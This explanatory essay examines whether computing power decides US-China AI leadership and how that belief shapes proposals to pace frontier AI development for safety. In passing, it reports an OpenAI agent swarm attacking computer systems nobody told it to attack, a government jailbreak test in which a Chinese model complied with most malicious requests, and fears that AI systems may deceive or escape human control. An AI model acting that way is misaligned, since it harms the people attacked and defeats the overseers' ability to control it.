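# Does computing power decide which nation leads in AI, and what does that belief do to safety?

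## What the claim says and where it came from

Modern AI runs on specialised chips, and companies in the United States and allied countries design and make the best ones. Many American officials and AI executives therefore conclude that the country with the most computing power, or "compute", from these chips will lead in AI. The belief that compute decides the contest between the United States and China has shaped American trade policy since 2022. It is now also part of the debate over whether AI companies can take more time and care in building their systems.

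In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that earlier that summer a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. Amodei wrote that slowing down would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

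In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access, meaning the rental of chips in another country's data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry responded by calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while trying to slow China down.

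The two requests depend on each other. If a shortage of chips holds China back, American companies can spend months on safety and stay ahead; if it does not, they may be giving up a lead they cannot regain. Amodei kept the two requests together in November, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he summed up the international part of the plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The safety proposal therefore depends partly on a belief about chips, which is made up of several separate beliefs.

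### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers find good values for them by training. The model predicts, say, the next word in a text, the computer measures the error and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and call the total used to train a model its training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, equivalent to 3,640 quadrillion calculations every second for a day.

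Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do many more calculations at once than ordinary processors. Engineers first built them to draw images on screens, and around 2010 to 2012 researchers found that they suited the training of neural networks. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has since doubled roughly every six months. Better chips explain some of that growth, but most of it came from developers buying more chips, because the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double.

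Using a finished model, which is called inference, also takes computing power. One running copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute went to running models. The same chips can often do either job, so a country's stock of compute has to be divided between building the next model and running the current one.

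### Scaling laws and effective compute

Scaling laws are the technical root of the belief. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's prediction error, called its loss, changed as they increased its size, its training data and its training compute. The loss fell smoothly, along a curve that mathematicians call a power law. In its simplest form:

loss ∝ (training compute)^(−α)

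Here α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by 11 per cent. The next 11 per cent reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute. These dependable but expensive returns explain much of why AI companies spend as they do. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curves had a different shape, and that for any fixed amount of compute there is a best split between a bigger model and more data. They did not overturn the general finding that greater scale improves performance.

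Scaling laws have two limits that matter for the argument about nations. Each law describes one kind of model trained in one way, so a better method moves the whole curve. Each law also predicts loss, not performance on a particular task, such as finding a flaw in a program. That performance can jump or stall while loss falls steadily, although researchers dispute how much of the unevenness comes from how they score the tests.

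Better methods are the reason analysts talk about effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Suppose country A has 900 units of compute and country B has 100. If their methods are equally efficient, A leads nine to one. If B's engineers find methods three times as efficient, B has 300 effective units and the gap shrinks to three to one. If A's engineers then learn the same methods, A has 2,700 effective units and the gap is nine to one again.

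*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that matched 2023's GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. Part of the saving came from better Nvidia chips, and GPT-4 was more than a year old, so the difference in cost doesn't mean that DeepSeek's algorithms were ten times as efficient. The paper adds that developers who find a more efficient method usually use it to train bigger models instead of spending less.

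### Four claims under one slogan

"Whoever has the most compute wins" can mean any of four things:

- The model claim: more compute makes a better model.
- The frontier claim: the country with more compute has the best models.
- The workforce claim: the country with more compute can run more AI workers.
- The power claim: the country with more compute gains national power.

The model claim has the best evidence behind it. Besides the scaling laws, IAPS points to a correlation between training compute and test scores that has held for over a decade. But the claim is about one model at a time, other things being equal, and models are trained by companies rather than countries. If country A, with its 900 units, has six rival labs that each put 30 units into their best model while customers use the rest, and country B puts 40 of its 100 units into a single run, then B has the best model, because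 more compute still makes a better model.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, even though the United States had more and better chips. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) still put the best American systems at least several months ahead, while calling such estimates uncertain. A lead of months is small compared with the chip gap, which one analysis puts at about nine to one. Anthropic says the lead is this small because Chinese labs have talented staff, get around the export rules, and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

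The workforce claim is about how many AI workers, meaning running copies of a model that carry out tasks, a country can run. That number is the compute the country has free for inference divided by the compute each worker uses. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues from the nine-to-one ratio that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' models were equally good. So the workforce claim could be true even if the frontier claim is false.

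A country with the best model and more chips can still run fewer AI workers than its rival. Suppose country A's model uses ten times as much compute per task as country B's slightly weaker one. If A has nine times as many chips, it can run fewer workers than B. This is plausible because developers can sometimes match a large model by running a small one many times and choosing the best answer. A shortage of electricity would have a similar effect, because chips can't run without power.

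Even a country with more AI workers may not turn them into strength. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI has no finish line, and that the gains come from getting the tools into factories, classrooms and armed forces. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a reply to Amodei's essay, asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and engineering talent are left out. Anthropic ranks model quality first among four fronts of competition, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval, but concedes that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by putting nearly-as-good AI to work faster.

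The claim about models and the claim about national power need separate evidence. Training curves support the first, but they support the second only with further assumptions about companies, prices, electricity and adoption. Advocates do offer arguments for those assumptions. Anthropic, for instance, argues that compute matters on every front because serving customers also takes chips. But it is a mistake to cite a scaling law as if it settled which country will be stronger.

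### From a research result to an export rule

The idea reached Washington quickly. In 2019 the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight. The scaling results of 2020 supported that view with measurements. The same year Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote a guide for policymakers, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Buchanan summarized the subject in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power.

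The triad describes the technology and does not by itself favour any country. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan's article in Foreign Affairs, argued that it favoured the United States. Policymakers, Buchanan wrote, focused on data, which China had plenty of, and treated computing power as a dull commodity. Yet American companies dominated the software for designing chips, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84 per cent of its chips. The United States and its allies could therefore slow China's AI by restricting chips or the machines that make them. They had already begun to do this. In 2018 the Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of one $150 million machine.

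The article was more careful than the slogan that followed. In the full text, which the magazine Majalla reprinted, Buchanan warned that export controls might bring diminishing returns and that shutting out Western competitors could help China build its own industry. Buchanan thought that restricting equipment was more promising than restricting chips, and that the opportunity to act would not last.

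Buchanan then joined the Biden White House. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a Wired report that traced the key work on export controls to a handful of people with ties to CSET and the White House science office, among them Buchanan, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and related technology, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the rules restricted chips based on their total processing power and how fast they exchange data with other chips. The speed of data exchange matters because a large training run splits its work over thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

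The argument has changed little since, though some of the people making it have changed employers. Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). This is one of the plainest statements of the view. The word "controllable" is important, because the best factor to control may not be the one that matters most.

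### Why chips attract regulators

Sastry and colleagues explain why compute is the easiest part of the triad to control. It is detectable because the largest AI computers hold tens of thousands of chips, draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and sit in buildings the size of several football fields. It is excludable because a chip is a physical object that its holder can keep others from using, whereas a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and operations in a way they cannot count talent. These traits are reinforced by a concentrated supply chain, in which a very small number of firms supply the whole world. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

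None of these traits shows that compute decides who leads. They would make chips a tempting target for regulators even if algorithms mattered more, just as property is attractive to tax because it cannot move. Sastry and colleagues say that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and that training compute is only a rough stand-in for capability. They also list ways around compute controls, such as spreading training across many small sites and building narrow systems that are dangerous but need little compute. Gupta and Reddie go further, arguing that American officials shifted from calling compute a bottleneck for advanced research to treating it as a measure of how dangerous a system is.

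### Compute as national power

Some writers state the power claim with few qualifications. IAPS compares compute to oil and steel in the twentieth century, describing it as scarce, concentrated and useful to both economies and armies, and cites the Allies' oil advantage over Germany and Japan in the Second World War. The comparison works best if AI agents become capable enough to turn compute directly into mental labour, which IAPS presents as a possibility for the coming decade or decades.

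The strongest version of the claim comes from a model of strategic competition in *AI Sovereignty* (June 2026), by Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories. They build the model up from a single cabinet of chips to the data centre and then to the nation, and assume that national power in AI is "determined by the focus nation's total zettaFLOPS of capability". A zettaFLOPS is a speed of 10²¹ operations per second. Their diagrams trace what contributes to that total, such as electricity, water, chips and skilled workers, and what limits it.

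It would be a mistake to cite this as evidence that compute produces power, because the authors say they are assuming that link. Their model is a set of cause-and-effect diagrams that they have not yet turned into a simulation. They also leave improvements in training efficiency out of scope, which means holding algorithmic efficiency fixed. Their own analogy counts against the link. They compare AI to air forces and note that a small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would fare well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. Total zettaFLOPS does not measure that difference in quality, which may be why their proposed scorecard adds counts of recent advanced models to the compute total.

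The model does show how a government might behave if it believed the assumption. It might see a rival's growing compute as a threat in itself, so each side would expand its own and have a reason to damage the other's supply. Clancy and Naugle include this arms race as a loop in their diagrams, with data centres as targets. They cite Iran's deliberate strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

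### What a safety tradeoff is

The safety cost is what a developer must give up to make a system safer. It can be compute, when chips test a model or monitor its behaviour instead of training the next one. It can be money, for researchers who work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Or it can be time, when a company holds back a finished model until outside evaluators have examined it. The safety cost of pacing is mainly time. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs use for it, while continuing to use existing AI.

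Safety work doesn't always slow a company down. By Parrack's account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and more careful work might have avoided some of that delay. When a safety measure does slow a company down, how much that matters depends on which of the four claims one holds. Suppose American labs are four months ahead and wait three months to test a new model while Chinese labs carry on. Under the frontier claim, they have lost three quarters of their lead. The workforce claim implies almost no loss, because the labs still have all their chips. Those chips run a model three months older than it might have been, and some that would have gone to research can run more AI workers in the meantime.

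People have used the US lead in chips to support opposite advice. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States should tighten its hold on chips and widen its lead, because a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Five months later, Parrack argued that the United States already has enough of an advantage in compute to pace AI development.

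## The view that the compute lead must be widened before anyone slows down

Anthropic's May 2026 paper makes the fullest case for widening the lead, and it begins with a political argument. Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and it does not want the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to have such systems first. Mass repression has always required many people to carry out surveillance and arrests. A government with powerful AI could do without many of them, and its army could deploy a new capability within weeks.

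On this view, even a few months can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

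The argument then runs from chips to safety:

1. Compute is the most important input to AI.
2. Better algorithms multiply compute and do not replace it.
3. Chinese labs stay close because they get around the export rules and copy American models.
4. If Washington stops both, the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.
5. A lead that size leaves room for caution, and a close race does not.

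### From chips to a two-year lead

Anthropic says that most of the improvement in AI over more than a decade came from using more compute. Talent, data and algorithms matter too, but each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but it lacks chips and the money to buy them on an American scale. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its rules. The Huawei figures compare two companies' output, whereas the elevenfold figure compares what two countries could use. Chhabra had similarly told the Senate that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and chips, and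 "meaningfully lags only on compute".

A common objection is that a shortage of chips will push Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. If countries A and B again have 900 and 100 units of compute and each spends a fifth on experiments, A has 180 units for research and B has 20, so A can run nine times as many experiments of the same size. A should then find more improvements, and it can apply each one to a bigger stock of chips.

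Anthropic expects the effect to grow as AI takes over more of the research. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A country with more chips could run more AI systems that do research, and its lead would compound.

The reasoning holds only if A's discoveries stay in A. If B's engineers can read about a new method in a published paper, or infer it from a finished model, B benefits from A's 180 units of experiments without running them. Better algorithms multiply the effect of compute, but the country with more compute will not necessarily have better algorithms.

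Anthropic treats the small gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence of cheating, though it looks like evidence against the theory that computing power decides who leads. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was outside the export rules in May because the rules covered sales but not rental. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic also accused three Chinese labs in February of distillation, using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect the outputs of its models.

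A crackdown on evasion would widen the lead if evasion is what keeps Chinese labs close, but it would add much less time if their own engineering explains most of it. Anthropic's examples show that evasion happens on a large scale, but they don't show how far behind the Chinese labs would be without it. Anthropic also doesn't show how it arrived at the 12-to-24-month lead in its good scenario, where Chinese labs match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030.

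### Why a close race would be dangerous

Anthropic's safety argument is the one about incentives: in a neck-and-neck race, companies would skimp on testing and governments would hold back from regulating.

Anthropic's evidence is mostly about Chinese labs. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards.

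These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that Chinese competition makes American companies cut corners, or that American companies would be more careful with a longer lead. Anthropic supports those two claims with a plausible account of how companies and governments are likely to behave, but they are the least tested part of the case.

### Earlier versions of the argument

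In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would automate AI research and compress years of progress into a much shorter period, which would also be the most dangerous one. He argued that a country two years ahead could use some of that time to get safety right, while a lead of two months would leave no margin. He therefore thought every month of lead mattered for safety as well as for power, and he wanted the labs to protect their lead by guarding their secrets far more closely.

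Amodei's best-known early statement was *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and many commentators declared the chip controls a failure. Amodei answered that costs had been falling for years and that companies spend the savings on smarter models. Amodei argued that models better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, so it mattered more than ever whether China could get the chips. The danger Amodei described was mainly military.

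In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security*, a report on how the United States could build data centres with partner countries and keep its advantage in compute. By then the compute lead was a policy goal in itself. The pacing essays of 2026 returned to Aschenbrenner's question of what the lead is for.

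### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei used to think a slowdown made little sense. The models of 2023 could not deceive anyone in a sustained way or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers had little to study. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that working on aligning those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it well.

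The September plan had three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal problems and would need government support.
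3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

A condition that Amodei attached to the plan links it to chips. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) critically quotes this condition, which is that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the CCP. If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pass them. Amodei thinks those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

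On this view, if a chip shortage puts China 18 months behind instead of six, American companies can spend 18 months on safety work instead of six without losing the lead. That is why Amodei pairs pacing with denying China chips and calls for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. The 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper roughly matches the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment.

An agreement with Beijing could provide the same time. *AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), a hostile reply in The Patriot Post, reports that Amodei would require such an agreement to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. Without one, American companies have only the time their lead gives them.

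In November Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give the company time to find out how the model behaves.

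Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound and widen the lead because AI systems will speed up the research that produces better ones. The waiting period would interrupt that process in America while it continued in China. Denying China chips is meant to make up the difference, since AI systems need chips to do that research.

Amodei does not insist on widening the lead first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the November essay answers worries about China partly by saying that the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The same essay backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei's position is close to that of Parrack, who thinks the present lead in compute is large enough to allow pacing, and to that of Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which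 compares safety costs of 1 or 2 per cent with a tenfold lead. The stricter view, that the lead must widen before anyone slows down, is closer to Anthropic's position in May.

### Who would spend the lead on safety?

In May, Anthropic asked Washington to close the loopholes in the chip rules, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. It did not promise that anyone would slow down. In its good scenario, the United States uses the lead to set international norms, strengthen its cyber defences and gain leverage over Beijing. Nobody slows down in that scenario, and American labs are still releasing models with sudden large gains in ability and extending their lead.

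One difficulty is that the lead is national, but each company decides for itself whether to slow down. Suppose two American labs are a month apart and the nearest Chinese lab is 18 months behind them. The leading lab can spend only a month on safety before the other American lab overtakes it. A wider lead over China doesn't change this unless a law or an agreement binds the American labs. Amodei's second step is meant to create such a law or agreement.

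American labs were already ahead of China's when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." One researcher's resignation is limited evidence, but it fits the worry that American companies care more day to day about racing each other than about racing China.

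A lead can also become a reason to refuse any delay. The Patriot Post quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, arguing in August that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. After Amodei's September essay, Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". A larger lead would weaken Zuckerberg's objection, since a month is a sixth of a six-month lead and only a twenty-fourth of a two-year one, but it would not weaken Trump's, which applies however large the lead is.

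The November proposals at least have numbers attached. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated their effect with his colleagues' model, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Proposed law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
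| The same wait, but 14 days | Anthropic's own experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run | Anthropic's own decision | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably somewhat too low |

The estimates for the proposed law are generous because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Even a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use only between a seventh and two fifths of a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it could use up most of a lead of several months.

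None of these waits gets longer as the lead grows. An agency could lengthen the legal one, but it would not have to if China fell further behind. Amodei's September condition limits how much American companies may slow down but sets no minimum. Tying the waits to the lead would take something like a rule that labs add a month of testing for every few months they gain on China. Without something like that, Washington could adopt the chip controls in full and the companies could use the whole gain to go faster.

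Some critics think that even a lead spent entirely on safety would be too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any plausible lead over China can provide. Lifland would rather pause AI research now and negotiate hard for an international deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, then changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

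The lead is also meant to do more than give developers time for caution. Anthropic says that talks with China on safety will go best while the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. But each month spent on caution shrinks that advantage, so the same month can't serve both purposes. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI systems may escape human control, yet assumes that China's systems will obey the Chinese state. If AI systems might not obey the state that built them, a longer American lead protects people only if American developers use it to solve that problem.

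Anthropic sells AI in the market it is asking Washington to reshape. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, cited by Stan, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. All three of its requests in May would help its business, and Shultz regards distillation as a commercial problem that Amodei has presented as a security threat. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it does so only some of the time.

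The policy could be right even if it suits Anthropic. The embedded evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait would constrain Anthropic too, and a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its place to an American rival. But the waiting period Anthropic has adopted is a two-week experiment. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

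## The view that the compute lead is already large enough to pay for safety

In a November 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, and that Washington should defend this advantage. Anthropic also holds that compute matters most and concludes from similar premises that the lead should grow, but Alexander concluded that the lead was already so large that safety rules could barely reduce it.

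### What safety rules would cost

Alexander estimated the cost of the bills then under debate, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Developers must also test whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help to build biological weapons, and tell the government if it could.

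Testing has the most obvious price. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run such tests on public models, and Alexander guessed their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay better than nonprofits, so he allowed $25 million. He expected the training of GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which makes the tests a thousandth of the bill or less. People at AI labs told him that the real burden would be staff, complexity and delay, and suggested 1 per cent all told. He added "maybe another 1%" for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and chips that report their location. If American models cost 2 per cent more to train, then:

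10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

American labs that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as big.

These are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If safety rules added 10 per cent to the cost, the lead would be 9.1 to 1, and even rules that doubled the cost would leave it at 5 to 1. The argument is weaker where it treats delay as an added training cost. A company can cover an extra 1 per cent by raising more money, but it can't recover a lost month that way.

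Alexander also doubted that safety rules would slow America at all relative to China. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models' weights from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

### Smuggling and chip sales

Alexander compared the 2 per cent with other things that change the lead. He wrote that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its newer chips. He found it strange that David Sacks, the White House's "AI and crypto czar", opposed safety regulation and also worked to loosen the chip controls.

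Alexander took the figures from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nvidia was lobbying to sell China a chip called the B30A, which was likely to have half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. IFP converted every chip into B300s. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000, and it assumed that American buyers get three quarters of the American chips that don't go to China. So:

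(0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

China makes so few chips of its own that even a small share of American production greatly changes the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If smugglers divert 4 per cent of American output, China gains about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than it makes itself, and the ratio falls to between 11 and 12. Alexander rounded this down to 10. If China legally buys about a quarter of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, the ratio falls to about 4. In IFP's most extreme case, where other American chip companies also sell to China, China leads by 1.1 to 1.

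IFP's 31 to 1 is a ratio of chips added in a single year, whereas the 10 to 1 in Alexander's safety sum is a ratio of all the compute each country has. IFP put the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at only about five to one. Smuggling also affects the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a third is right, a lead of 10 to 1 would have been 15 to 1 without the smuggled chips.

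Kozlowskyj (2026), in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, reports that two months after Alexander's essay, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 chips and began to judge each application. Chinese firms had ordered more than 2 million of them. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory and has roughly a quarter of a B300's processing power, so 2 million are worth about 500,000 B300s, three times what IFP expected China to make in the year. If Nvidia delivered them all, the 31 to 1 lead would drop to about 8 to 1, before counting any smuggled chips. These ratios are imprecise, since a later IFP analysis put the starting lead anywhere from 21 to 1 to 49 to 1, depending on which kind of arithmetic is used to rate Nvidia's chips.

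Even so, the changes from chip policy are far larger than 2 per cent, so someone who opposes testing rules to protect the lead ought to care much more about export licences. IFP draws a conclusion similar to Anthropic's from its own figures. Its August 2026 guest post for the economics blog Noahpinion, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommended extending the lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks".

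### Converting chips into months

Alexander wrote that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. He didn't show the conversion, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower has g^t times what it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R. Taking natural logarithms:

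t = ln R ÷ ln g

If R is 10 and t is one year, g is 10. If t is two years, g is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. So Alexander's range implies that China's effective compute grows by a factor of 3.2 to 10 each year, which is reasonable. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, g is 4 before any gain from better algorithms, and the lag is about 20 months.

The leader is growing too, of course. If both sides grow at the same rate, the follower stays t years behind. The same formula puts the other ratios into months:

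| American lead in compute | Lag if China grows 10 times a year | Lag if China grows 3.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 1 (IFP, no exports or smuggling) | 18 months | 36 months |
| 10 to 1 (Alexander's starting point) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9.8 to 1 (after safety rules) | 11.9 months | 23.8 months |
| 4 to 1 (IFP, modest B30A sales) | 7 months | 14 months |

For the rows that use IFP's figures, the calculation assumes that the yearly ratio lasts long enough to become the ratio of total compute. On this basis, the full safety burden Alexander estimates would set the United States back three to six days.

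But the reported lag is shorter than the formula predicts. Jake Sullivan, formerly Joe Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), and added that the push to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety. In November, Dan Wang gave a lead of six to nine months and a compute ratio of about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. For a sevenfold gap to mean a lag of only six to nine months, China's effective compute would have to grow 13- to 49-fold a year.

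Two things could explain the mismatch. Chinese labs may get much of their progress by copying, which raises their effective compute without new chips. Or the national ratio may be the wrong one to put into the formula, since individual labs train the models. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. With a g of 10, that ratio gives a lag of six and a half months, close to what Sullivan said.

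### Forethought's case for pacing

In an article for Forethought, a research organisation, Parrack accepts that the United States leads in models by only a few months but argues that it should care more about its nine-to-one lead in compute, which takes years to close. This argument doesn't depend on converting the compute lead into months. A country can use that lead to do research faster or to run more AI workers.

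Research speeds up less than in proportion to compute, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold edge makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' AI is equally good. If speed rises as a power of compute, the exponent is:

ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

A lab's speed grows roughly with the square root of its compute, so it needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The estimate is sensitive to that exponent, and whether 0.5 is right depends on how much clever researchers can get done with few experiments.

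If that is right, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research with 29 per cent of the compute it would otherwise use. Or it could use twice as much compute on research as the Chinese lab, go about 1.4 times as fast, and have 43 per cent left for safety and security. So Parrack thinks a lab can slow down and still widen its lead.

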